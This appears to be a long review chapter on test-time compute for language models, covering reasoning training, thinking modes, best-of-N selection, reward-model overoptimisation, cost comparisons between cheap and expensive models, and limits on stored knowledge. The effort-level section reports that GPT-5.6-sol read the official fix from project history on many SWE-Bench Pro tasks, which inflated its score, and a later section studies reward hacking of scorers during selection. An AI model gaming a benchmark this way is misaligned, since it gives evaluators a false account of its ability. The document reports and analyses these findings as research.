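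One stage of the reinforcement learning discouraged long answers by shifting as much as 0.2 of reward from longer correct answers to shorter correct answers to the same question. For example, if answers of 10,000 and 20,000 tokens are both correct, the shorter one earns 1.2 and the longer one 0.8.

Extra compute beyond a single answer adds little to the headline score. Xu and colleagues had the model write 32 solutions to each problem, extract five key claims from each solution, and judge whether each claim was true. They weighted each solution's vote by the fifth power of the share of its claims judged true, so one claim judged false cut the weight to about a third. This raised AIME 2026 accuracy from 94.3% to 97.1%, a gain of less than one problem, and used more than 32 times the compute. Accuracy rose more on a 2025 contest held by Harvard and MIT students (HMMT), from 89.3% to 95.4%.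 The table doesn't include a plain majority vote for comparison.

### Thinking switched on and off

Testing one model with and without reasoning tokens isolates their effect more cleanly. Many newer models make this easy. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), for instance, describes open models whose users can turn thinking on or off for each request.

*Think Twice* (2026), a report on the Metis-1.6 models, gives scores for both modes at two sizes:

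| Test | 2.9 billion, off | 2.9 billion, on | 10.2 billion, off | 10.2 billion, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 27.1% | 0.0% | 67.5% |
| AIME 2026 | 0.0% | 31.3% | 6.7% | 67.5% |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 0.0% | 16.3% | 13.3% | 62.9% |
| HMMT, February 2026 | 0.0% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 63.6% |

The smaller model with thinking on does much better than the larger one with thinking off, which supports the claim that test-time compute can replace size. But the larger model gains at least about twice as much from thinking, so the gap between them widens when both use it. The smaller model's gains are larger on easier problems. On the 2023 AMC, a contest that students take before AIME, thinking raised its score from 22.5% to 60.3%.

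These results probably overstate what long reasoning adds over ordinary written working. Developers may train the direct mode to give brief answers, and a model that writes only a few lines will fail most AIME problems, even if it could solve more of them by writing at greater length. The comparison does show that training alone isn't enough, since the same parameters solve almost none of the problems without the long reasoning. Extra tokens alone weren't enough either, as GPT-4o gained little from them without the training.

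In *Kinetics*, Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the token limit instead, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. When they counted only FLOPs, each model size was the best choice over some range of budgets on AIME 2024. When they also counted the cost of reading the KV cache, the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models even at accuracies below 40%. Only the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models were worth running beyond 10,000 tokens. For the R1 distilled models, the threshold was lower, at 7 billion parameters.

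This finding concerns value for money on a data-centre chip. Small models may still become more accurate with longer reasoning chains, which matters to someone whose computer can't hold a larger model.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model has already produced, so it may only make existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by comparing models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models solved more when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made good answers more likely without adding new ones, whereas distillation could teach a student model reasoning that it didn't have.

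DeepSeek's method gives some reason to expect this, because the model learns nothing from a question when all its sampled answers are wrong. Xu and colleagues similarly removed questions that their model always got right or always got wrong, and gave most weight to those it solved about half the time.

One objection is that coverage counts lucky guesses, and a model that guesses more widely will make more of them. Another is that the training may have been too short. As a model improves, it starts to solve an occasional problem that was previously beyond it, and it can then learn from those correct answers. *ProRL* (2025), a paper from Nvidia, reported that much longer training let a 1.5-billion-parameter model solve some tasks it had previously failed regardless of the number of attempts. However, that model started from one of DeepSeek's distilled models, so it had already been trained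 on a stronger model's outputs.

The two sides may both be right about different amounts and kinds of training. For a user, the dispute matters less than it seems, because someone still has to pick the right answer from the attempts. With 100 attempts on MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost about half of its coverage in that selection. With 64 attempts on AIME 2024, R1 had 90.0% coverage, and voting reached 86.7%. The models and tests differ, but R1 lost far less in selection. Even if reinforcement learning adds no new ability, it does much of the selecting during training that a user without a verifier couldn't do later.

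Training a small model on checkable problems without a teacher should therefore make it more reliable on problems it sometimes solves, but may not enable it to solve problems it never has. The training helps less when a perfect checker, such as a proof checker, is available at test time, because repeated sampling can find the same rare correct answers.

### Long traces and very small models

A strong teacher may also be too advanced for a very small student. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that models with up to 3 billion parameters didn't consistently benefit from long reasoning traces or larger teachers. They often learned more from shorter traces or smaller teachers, and a mix of long and short traces worked better than long traces alone.

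Small size alone doesn't prevent a model from learning from long reasoning traces, since DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model and VibeThinker-3B both did. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples, and Weibo, which trained VibeThinker-3B, introduced the hardest traces only after a broader first round of training. But someone with only a few thousand examples would do well to include short solutions.

Bui, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Reasoning Gap in Vietnamese with Small Language Models*, tried a similar low-budget approach. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on s1's traces, translated into Vietnamese, and tested it on 1,010 elementary mathematics problems. The original model already scored 4.05 out of 5 for accuracy, and the main gain was a 77% rise in the score for the quality of its explanations. The same Gemini model translated the traces and graded the answers, so it may have favoured answers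 in the traces' style.

Bui and colleagues also found that a prompt requiring the model to label each thought, action and observation did worse than one simply asking it to reason step by step. They recommend using the step-by-step prompt and taking a vote among a few answers, which needs no teacher.

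## Comparisons in dollars against a stronger model

Someone who uses models through a paid service is billed in dollars and doesn't see the FLOPs used. They can pay for several attempts from a cheap model or one attempt from an expensive model. Yang and colleagues compared these options in October 2026 with SELF-POT, a benchmark that covers mathematics, programming and multi-step computer tasks. They counted every model call towards each method's cost, including calls that judge or criticise an answer.

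### Five cheap models and one expensive one

Of SELF-POT's 350 tasks, 60 are competition mathematics problems and 100 are programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Another 160 come from AppWorld, where a model completes errands in simulated apps, and 30 from Terminal-Bench, where it works at a command line. Yang and colleagues fixed the set before testing on it, and left out every task that a model had seen while they were developing their methods.

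The five lower-cost models are DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Flash for short), MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5, Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS-120B. All five are cheap but not small. GPT-OSS-120B has about 120 billion parameters, and Qwen3-Next has 80 billion, although it uses only 3 billion of them per token. SELF-POT therefore tests whether a cheap model can replace an expensive one, and provides little evidence about models that would run on a laptop. The expensive model is Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which always answers once. It costs $20 per million output tokens, compared with $1.20 for Flash.

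On mathematics and programming, the cheap models work in up to four ways:

- They answer once, with a limit of 131,072 tokens.
- They make two attempts, and a rule that needs no model calls picks one. In programming, the rule picks the program that passes more of the public examples, the sample inputs and outputs printed with a contest problem. In mathematics it is a vote, which achieves almost nothing with two answers because ties go to the first.
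- They make three attempts, then read all three and choose one.
- They answer, criticise the answer, and revise it if they find a fault. Only Flash and Qwen3-Next can hold enough text to do this.

The second method may use up to twice the tokens of a single answer, and the last two up to four times. Flash did best of the five overall:

| Tasks | Opus 5.5, one attempt | Flash, one attempt | Flash, best result with extra compute |
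|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60) | 57 at $0.103 | 46 at $0.051 | 52 at $0.176 |
| Programming (100) | 93 at $0.028 | 99 at $0.013 | 99 at $0.027 |
| App workflows (160) | 148 at $0.097 | 78 at $0.020 | 82 at $0.020 |
| Terminal tasks (30) | 13 at $1.930 | 3 at $0.307 | 3 at $0.363 |

The dollar figures are average costs per task, whether or not the model solved it.

### Mathematics

Flash solved six more mathematics problems with three attempts and a judge than with a single attempt, but this setup cost 70% more than Opus and solved five fewer problems. The gain over a single attempt is uncertain because each method ran once on each problem and the improvement isn't statistically significant after correction for the study's 44 comparisons.

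Flash's output tokens cost a seventeenth as much as those of Opus, but a single answer costs half as much. If output tokens account for nearly the whole cost, Flash wrote about 42,000 tokens per problem and Opus about 5,000. GLM-5, at $3.20 per million output tokens, cost $0.175 per problem, which is more than Opus, and solved only 39. Listed token prices seem to be a misleading guide to cost in many other cases too. *The Price of Thinking* cites a comparison of reasoning models in which the order of listed token prices did not match the order of actual costs in about a third of 336 cases.

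Yang and colleagues priced Flash at DeepSeek's peak rate, although most of their calls ran off-peak, when the rate is about half. At half price, three attempts and a judge cost $0.088, which is less than one answer from Opus. A vote among the three answers costs $0.072 and solves 50 problems.

The price of one Opus answer buys only two Flash answers at peak rates and four at half price, far fewer than the hundreds of attempts in earlier experiments. Better selection wouldn't have been enough either, because Flash's three attempts included a correct answer on only 54 problems.

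### Cost per solved task

A cheap model that often fails can be expensive to use. One way to account for this is to divide the total bill, including failed attempts, by the number of tasks solved. In mathematics, the cost per solved task is about 11 cents for Opus, 7 cents for Flash answering once, and 20 cents for Flash with three attempts and a judge.

Including failed attempts in the cost can change which setting is cheapest. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) tests how well agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, recover when their tools change. It reports that one agent used 13,274 tokens per solved task with low reasoning effort and 9,741 with medium effort. The agent used more tokens per solved task at low effort because it failed more often.

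A model can score well on this measure by solving only easy tasks. GPT-OSS-120B has the lowest figure in mathematics, at about 5 cents, but it solved just 32 of the 60 problems. Another 5 cents wouldn't necessarily buy a solution to one of the other 28. A wrong answer also counts as no worse than a missing one.

The cost of each additional solution is more useful for someone deciding whether to spend more. At peak rates, going from one Flash answer to three with a judge costs $7.50 more over the 60 problems and solves six more, or $1.25 per additional problem solved. Switching to Opus instead costs about $3.10 more and solves 11 more, or about 28 cents per additional problem solved.

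Even at half price, Opus is the better use of extra money. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that a user can mix two systems by choosing between them at random. Sending 80% of the mathematics problems to Opus and the rest to Flash for a single answer would cost about $0.088 per problem, the same as Flash with three attempts and a judge, and should solve about 55 problems instead of 52. Repeated attempts with Flash therefore make sense mainly for someone who can't use Opus.

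### Finding a correct program and submitting it

In programming, Flash beat the official Opus score without extra compute. It solved 99 of 100 problems with one attempt at each, for less than half the cost of Opus. GPT-OSS-120B also beat the official Opus score, with 97 correct when it made two attempts, but at $0.052 per problem it cost nearly twice as much.

That second win depends on the grading system not having numpy, a common Python library. Six of the seven programs that Opus got wrong used numpy, and all six passed once it was installed, which puts Opus at 99, level with Flash. Opus could have caught the error by running its programs before submitting them, but it didn't. The problems are also too easy to separate these two models, which may have seen them before, since all had been public for more than a year.

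The other models show more clearly what extra attempts can do. Yang and colleagues split a method's success into two parts:

share solved = coverage × share of covered tasks on which the method submits a correct candidate

Five models each attempted 100 problems, for a total of 500 cases. With three attempts, at least one program was correct in 457 cases, or 91%. When each model judged its own programs, it submitted a correct one in 376 cases, or 82% of those 457. The same models had solved 419 cases with a single attempt, so adding two attempts and a judge made the results worse.

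In 64 of the 81 lost cases, the system made no valid choice and submitted nothing, so most of this loss wasn't due to bad judgement. A fallback that submits the first non-empty program raises the total from 376 to 437 without any further model calls. In 44 of the 61 cases it recovers, all the available programs were correct, so any of them would have worked.

Choosing programs by public examples raises the total to 453 and removes the judge, which cuts the cost by 12% to 49%, depending on the model. The examples help most in the 98 cases where a model wrote both correct and incorrect programs. They led to a correct submission in 94 of those cases, compared with 78 for the fallback and 61 for the judge. No correct program failed a public example.

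Yang and colleagues devised these alternatives after the main runs, using the saved programs, so they might have favoured rules that suited these cases. But the two-attempt method, which they fixed in advance, also chooses by public examples, and it solved 450. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having a second program and a cheap way to check it, which many requests for new software don't provide.

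Better selection helped GLM-5 most, raising its score from 66 with one attempt to 87 with three. With three attempts, GLM-5 cost $0.306 per problem, about 23 times as much as a single attempt by Flash, which solved 99.

In mathematics, where no examples exist, a judge did only slightly better than a vote. Across 292 sets of three answers, judging with the same fallback gave 186 correct submissions, while voting gave 182 and cost 12% to 21% less. Qwen3-Next had at least one correct answer on 38 problems, but its judge picked a correct one on only 30, compared with the 31 the model solved by answering once.

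Flash and Qwen3-Next started with 252 correct answers and 68 wrong ones across mathematics and programming. Revision made only two of the correct answers wrong and corrected only two of the wrong ones, and one change in each direction came from a response that had run out of tokens. By contrast, the PaLM 2 model that Snell and colleagues trained to revise turned 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. Current reasoning models do this much less often, probably because they have already checked their work before the revision starts, which also leaves little for revision to fix.

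### Errands and terminal tasks

The gaps are largest on tasks that require many actions. On app workflows, Flash costs about 4 cents per solved task and Opus about 10, but Flash fails on slightly more than half of the tasks. A user can discard a wrong mathematics answer and try again, but an agent that fails may already have changed someone's files or messages, and that damage may be expensive to repair.

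For the same reason, Yang and colleagues had a model write two or four plans and choose one to carry out, rather than make several complete attempts and keep the best. Choosing among plans lowered the five models' average score on app workflows by more than four percentage points.

That result is weak evidence about whether comparing plans helps a model that can follow the required procedure, because many runs failed before carrying out a plan. The models had to write their plans without using tools and then name their choice in a set format. With two plans, GPT-OSS-120B failed at one of these stages on 117 of 160 tasks, and MiniMax failed on 159. MiniMax's score fell from 19 solved tasks to one, and its cost fell from 9 cents per task to a tenth of a cent because it had done almost nothing. A better interface might fix these failures.

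Flash did usually follow the procedure, and its score rose from 78 to 82 with two plans. But it solved 34 tasks that it had failed when working normally and failed 30 that it had solved. With one run per task, a net gain of four could easily be chance. Pausing every two steps to review its progress lowered Flash's score to 55, a difference that remains significant after correction.

Flash solved at most three of the 30 terminal tasks with any method, and GLM-5 and Qwen3-Next solved none. GPT-OSS and MiniMax also solved none when answering once, so Yang and colleagues didn't test them with more compute. Opus solved 13, at about $4.45 per solved task.

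### Paying for more reasoning effort

Many services let users buy extra reasoning by raising an effort setting. Kapoor and colleagues tested this in 2025 as part of 21,730 agent runs that cost about $40,000. They compared two settings for three Claude models and OpenAI's o4-mini. In 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. Their claim in the abstract that more effort reduced accuracy in most runs is too strong, because the 21 include ties.

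Their high setting for the Claude models was also only 4,096 reasoning tokens, 1/32 of what Yang and colleagues allowed for one mathematics answer. So the result is evidence that a little more reasoning often doesn't help agents, but it doesn't show what a lot more would do.

Cost also depends on the software around the model. On one web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 with one agent program cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, though their accuracies differed by only two percentage points. The most expensive system was among the best choices for its cost on just one of nine benchmarks.

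*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models over a wider range of effort settings. More effort often solved more tasks, but on tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. With GPT-5.6-sol, the average cost of such a task on SWE-Bench Pro, a software-repair benchmark, rose from $0.27 to $1.24. The agent made about twice as many model calls, and each call processed a longer history.

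Turning reasoning off doesn't reliably save money. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 with low reasoning effort, so running it without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

Some of the extra effort on SWE-Bench Pro went into searching for the existing fix. GPT-5.6-sol read the official fix in the project's history on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

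One recommended method is to start with the lowest effort and retry at the highest only if a check shows that the first attempt failed. This solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort, for every model and benchmark, and reduced the typical cost by 25% on AIME and 42% on GPQA Diamond. However, the method gets a second attempt whenever the first is wrong, while the fixed setting gets only one. On AIME and GPQA, a check that reliably detects wrong answers amounts to having the answer key, so the method mainly suits software with good tests.

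### GPT-4o against a reasoning model

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of problems than SELF-POT, including scheduling, navigation and logic puzzles. It counts tokens and model calls instead of dollars. It also assumes a perfect verifier, so many of its results measure coverage rather than what a user would receive.

One test was the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities and back to the start. On easy versions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 42% to 95% with extra calls, nearly matching the reasoning model o1. The researchers allowed up to 256 separate attempts, or 32 rounds of feedback from a critic that had the right answer. On hard versions, extra calls brought no significant improvement.

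A user could get the benefit of the separate attempts without a perfect verifier. If any attempt has found the shortest route, the user can pick it out by comparing lengths, even though proving that a route is the shortest possible is as hard as finding it.

Balachandran and colleagues' result on GPQA Diamond is less convincing. The best of five GPT-4o answers came within 3.5 percentage points of the best reasoning model's average, which they take as a sign that GPT-4o often produces sound reasoning that a good verifier could select. But the questions have four options, so five random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time, about the same as the best reasoning models' average scores of 76% to 78%.

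They also found that token use varies widely between models with similar accuracy, and between repeated runs of one model on the same question. DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME 2025 but used at least five times as many tokens. A buyer therefore can't predict the bill from the price list, even for a question that the model always gets right.

### What a bill leaves out, and how fast it changes

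A service's bill doesn't include the user's time. Sun and colleagues valued waiting at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour and found that, for GPT-5.6-terra on terminal tasks, waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost at every setting they compared. Their estimate assumes that the user does nothing else while the agent works, so it is probably too high for most people. Waiting time still counts against sequential methods such as revision.

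Prices also change quickly. OpenAI had cut the price of o3 by 80% by the time Kapoor and colleagues wrote. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports that the recorded prices for eight of 14 models were conditional, about to expire, recently cut, or different from those listed by the service that supplied the models.

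## Tasks where no program can check the answer

In the SELF-POT programming tests, a few printed examples were enough to pick a correct program almost every time one was available. Questions about medical scans and requests for cover letters come with no such examples. A scan has a correct reading that the user doesn't know yet, so researchers can test methods on older scans whose diagnoses doctors later confirmed. But two careful readers may disagree about which draft of a cover letter is better, so a high score there means only that a method agrees with certain readers, or with a model trained to imitate them.

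### Substitutes for a test suite

Majority voting, which picks the answer a model gives most often, can be used to choose a diagnosis from a fixed list but not to choose between cover letters, because each one is worded differently. Voting is riskier with a small model because its most common answer is more often wrong.

A reward model can score answers of any length. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which a person or a stronger model has marked the better one, with the same ranking loss that Guan and colleagues used for solution steps. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters did little better than chance, as did larger ones trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

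A general language model can also judge the answers without extra training. However, a small judge may make the same mistakes as the small model that wrote the answers. It may also fail to state its choice in a usable form, which was the main problem with the judges in SELF-POT's programming tests.

A rubric splits the judgment into separate criteria. Bui and colleagues had a Gemini model grade Vietnamese mathematics answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, explanation, logic and cultural fit, with rules such as capping the logic score at 2 if the answer contained invented facts. They also gave the model a reference solution, which a user wouldn't have at run time. Without one, a small judge would have to solve the problem itself to grade accuracy, though it might still detect a missing step.

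Self-revision avoids the choice between answers, but a small model may overlook the real fault or change something that was right.

### How best-of-N exploits a scorer

As N grows, best-of-N finds more good answers, but also more that the scorer merely overrates. Gao and colleagues measured this over-optimisation in an artificial setup because enough human judgments would have cost too much. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead of people to mark the better answer in each pair. They then trained scorers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these pairs, used them to select answers, and rated the selected answers with the 6-billion-parameter model.

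For best-of-N with n attempts, the improvement in quality followed

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

KL divergence measures how far selection moves the answers away from what the model would normally write. It is 0 for one attempt, about 1.8 for 16, and 5.9 for 1,000. The constant α reflects how much selection helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the scorer's errors outweigh that benefit. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls.

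The table uses invented values, with α = 1 for both scorers. The improvements are in standard deviations of the large model's scores.

| Attempts | Improvement, weaker scorer (β = 0.3) | Improvement, stronger scorer (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 43 | 0.83 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 1.22 |
| 60,000 | 0.16 | 1.16 |

Quality peaks at about 43 attempts with the weaker scorer and about 1,400 with the stronger one. With the weaker scorer, drawing 10,000 attempts gives a worse answer than drawing four. Gao and colleagues found that β falls smoothly as the scorer gets larger, so anyone whose computer can hold only a small scorer should stop earlier. They chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 attempts, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

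Gao and colleagues think the decline comes from answers unlike those the scorer was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the scorer may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra text has stopped helping. Random noise in the scores can't explain the decline. If a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking answers with higher scores still raises quality on average, though by less than the scores rise.

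They also compared answering models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The smaller one gained more from selection, which is encouraging for small models, and quality peaked at almost the same number of attempts for both. But this covers only two sizes, and the large scorer is an imperfect stand-in for people. If it gives high scores to answers that people wouldn't prefer, those answers still count as improvements in the experiment.

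### More comparisons, or more caution

Better training data should delay the decline. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived how much it can help in a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a normal distribution. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

More attempts help only while K is smaller than log M. After that, the user needs more comparisons, but these help little, since going from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

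To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of quality and trained scorers with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They evaluated each scorer on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest scorer, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality and log M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. The advantage of √(log M) is clearer for the larger scorers. The results for all three scorers are inconsistent with gains proportional to M or even √M.

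Someone who can't get more comparisons can select less aggressively. Soft best-of-N picks each answer with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), the same weighting that REBASE uses to share out continuations. It nearly always picks the top-scoring answer when λ is high, and it ignores the scores when λ = 0. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) tested this on 60,000 answers to one prompt, using a scorer that ranked answers wrongly only within the top 5%. With about 50 or more attempts, soft best-of-N with the best λ gave roughly 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-N.

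Finding the best λ or N requires some answers of known quality. HedgeTune, a tuning method from Khalaf and colleagues, needs such a sample once and looks for the point where true quality stops rising. Khalaf and colleagues support the method with a theorem that true quality changes direction at most once as N grows, but the theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose answers are good only if they score between the 90th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.9th. Best-of-N then returns a good answer 73% of the time with 25 attempts, 31% with 300 and 95% with 3,000. Real scorers may rarely behave like this, but a user should check several values of N instead of assuming that the first peak is the only one.

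*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proposes InferenceTimePessimism, a method that limits how strongly selection can favour a rare answer, however high its score. On GSM8K with an open reward model, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism levelled off. The user still has to set how cautious the method should be.

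No selection method can fully make up for a bad scorer, and the possible loss is larger when good answers are rare. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the chosen answer falls short of the best by at least

¼ √(C · ε²)

Here ε² is the scorer's average squared error, and C is roughly one divided by the share of the model's answers that are good. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the scorer is typically off by 0.1. If 4% of a model's answers are good, the worst-case loss is at least 0.125. For a weaker model, with 0.25% good answers, it is at least 0.5. Typical losses may be much smaller, but the same scorer can cause a larger loss with a small model.

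These studies used general instructions, a summarising task and school mathematics, so they are only indirect evidence about translation, medicine or law, where scorers may make different mistakes.

### Whether judging is easier than answering

A model's ability to judge answers is hard to compare directly with its ability to generate them, though people often justify using a model as its own judge by claiming that it judges better than it generates. If a model answers 30% of questions correctly, a judge that rejects every answer is right 70% of the time but useless, because it never identifies a correct answer.

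A judge can help only if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. By the formula for imperfect verifiers, redrawing until it accepts an answer raises accuracy from 30% to 39%. So even a poor judge can help, provided it doesn't repeat the generator's mistakes.

Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026), in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, provide some evidence on how this changes with size. They tested models that answer questions about images. In one method, the model wrote several chains of thought and took a vote. In another, it read several of its own chains and then wrote a final answer, which combines judging with further reasoning. These are the results for Qwen3-VL on WeMath, a mathematics test, and LogicVista, a set of logic problems:

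| Parameters | WeMath, vote | WeMath, reading its own chains | LogicVista, vote | LogicVista, reading its own chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 64.3% | 58.7% | 46.9% | 41.1% |
| 4 billion | 74.3% | 75.4% | 63.0% | 60.9% |
| 8 billion | 76.9% | 77.5% | 61.6% | 63.6% |
| 32 billion | 80.4% | 81.4% | 68.8% | 70.8% |

The smallest model did much worse when it read its own chains than when it took a vote over their answers, while the two largest did slightly better by reading. The running times suggest that voting used more chains than reading did, so the trend across model sizes is more informative than any single row. The older Qwen2.5-VL models show no such trend. For a very small model, voting seems the safer choice wherever the answers can be counted.

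This trend is consistent with the earlier finding that small generators gain a lot from a shared verifier, because a weak model may miss mistakes in its own work that a stronger verifier would catch.

### Several weak judges

Averaging several scores cancels some of their errors. Suppose true quality and a scorer's noise have equal variance. Half of any apparent gain in score is then real, according to Gao and colleagues' noise formula. With the average of four scorers whose noise is independent, 80% is real. But if half of the noise variance is common to all four, only 62% is real, and adding more such scorers cannot raise this above 67%.

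The judges in Iyengar's data shared many errors in this way, but the combined verifiers described earlier show that weak judges can still be useful together. Adding a judge from a different model family would probably help more than adding another copy of the same judge. Averaging also doesn't remove a preference that all the scorers share, such as one for long answers.

### Revision without outside feedback

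Sammani and colleagues also had each model revise its chain of thought without telling it whether its answer was right. Across four sizes of Qwen3-VL and five tests, revision lowered accuracy in 14 of 20 cases compared with keeping the first chain. Four of the six improvements were on LogicVista, and none exceeded two percentage points. Revision also roughly doubled the running time.

The older models did far worse on RealWorldQA, which asks about positions and distances in photographs. Revision cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 66% to 48%, and that of the 72-billion-parameter version from 68% to 50%. The larger model lost as many points as the smaller one, but none of the newer Qwen3-VL models lost more than four. When the researchers cut off the 72-billion-parameter model's text after 300 tokens, it regained ten of the lost points, so much of the loss came from writing too much.

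Revision also changed little in SELF-POT. Revising without new information, such as a failed test or a search result, seems a poor use of extra compute.

### Questions about images

The main comparison by Sammani and colleagues is between a 4-billion-parameter model with extra compute and a 32-billion-parameter model that answers immediately. The tests have answer keys, but the models had no way to check an answer. MMStar tests a mix of skills, and HallusionBench tests whether a model is misled about what an image shows.

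| Qwen3-VL model and method | MMStar | RealWorldQA | HallusionBench | WeMath | LogicVista | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, immediate answer | 61.7% | 71.8% | 70.7% | 58.2% | 40.9% | 0.1 |
| 4B, chain of thought | 68.6% | 69.8% | 75.5% | 71.6% | 57.6% | 5.9 |
| 4B, vote | 71.1% | 72.6% | 75.0% | 74.3% | 63.0% | 44.8 |
| 32B, immediate answer | 72.7% | 77.3% | 74.8% | 66.0% | 44.4% | 0.2 |
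| 32B, chain of thought | 74.9% | 74.6% | 78.1% | 79.4% | 66.5% | 12.2 |

With a chain of thought, the small model beats the large model's immediate answers on three of the five tests, including by 13 points on LogicVista, but takes about 30 times as long. When the large model also writes a chain of thought, it scores higher than the small model's vote on all five tests, in about a quarter of the time. On this hardware, the small model is worth choosing only if it is accurate enough for the task or the large model doesn't fit in memory.

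Both models in the table did worse on RealWorldQA when they used a chain of thought. To see why, Sammani and colleagues removed the image from the model's memory partway through its answers. Removing it after about 200 tokens hardly changed accuracy, because by then the model was relying mostly on its own text. Writing more helps the model reason about what it has already seen, but does little to correct a misreading of the image.

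Earlier studies had found little benefit from chains of thought in small vision models. Sammani and colleagues tested two of the models from those studies and found that they often answered immediately instead of reasoning as instructed. This kind of prompting can help a small model only if the model follows instructions well.

### Mathematics in lower-resource languages

*Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models on 250 grade-school problems in each of 17 African languages. The models had to reason in the language of the question, and the limit on each answer was raised from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. The table gives average coverage with 12 attempts, which is the share of problems that at least one attempt got right. A user without the answer key would get fewer right answers, because they couldn't always tell which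 attempt was correct.

| Parameters | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 7.4% | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| 4 billion | 13.7% | 17.6% | 19.2% |
| 8 billion | 14.7% | 18.4% | 19.4% |

The smallest model gained less than two points from four times the tokens, and the others gained about five. Liu, Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model needs to be large enough to use the extra tokens, but size helped little beyond 4 billion parameters. With twice the token limit, which makes the computation roughly equal, the 4-billion-parameter model had higher coverage than the 8-billion-parameter model. Some of the gain may come from models having room to finish their answers, since answers in the wrong format counted as failures.

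The averages combine very different results for different languages. At 4,096 tokens, coverage in Swahili rose from 15% with the smallest model to 69% with the largest. In Igbo it was about 4% for all three models, so neither more parameters nor more tokens made up for what the models lacked in that language.

Training helped the smallest model more than extra tokens did. The researchers used the model as its own teacher, giving the teacher an English translation and solution that the student didn't see. After training on 500 problems translated into the 17 languages, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 13.2% coverage with 1,024 tokens, while the untrained version reached 9.1% with 4,096.

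Bui and colleagues' Vietnamese results fit this pattern. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-1.7B's average rubric score for a single chain of thought from 3.19 to 4.59 out of 5, and voting among five answers then added only 0.10. Voting compares only the final answers, so it doesn't directly select the clearer explanations that training produced.

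## Facts a small model never stored

Neither larger models nor longer answers helped with the Igbo problems, probably because the models had learned too little of the language. Missing facts cause the same problem. A model can work out 17 × 24 while it answers, but it can recall the year a particular bridge opened only if training stored that year in its parameters. A small model has room for fewer such facts.

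### How much fits in the parameters

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites two estimates of how much a language model can store. Experiments with synthetic facts gave about 2 bits per parameter, and later work on GPT-style models gave about 3.6. At 2 bits, a model with 1 billion parameters holds at most 0.25 gigabytes of facts, and one with 70 billion holds at most 17.5. At 3.6 bits, the limits are 0.45 and 31.5 gigabytes.

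Storing a university's founding year takes about 9 bits if it could be any year from 1500 to 2025, so a 1-billion-parameter model has room for about 220 million founding years. In practice it can hold far fewer, because the same parameters also have to store the universities' names, the grammar of the languages it writes, and whatever it uses to reason. Li cites another estimate, that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters.

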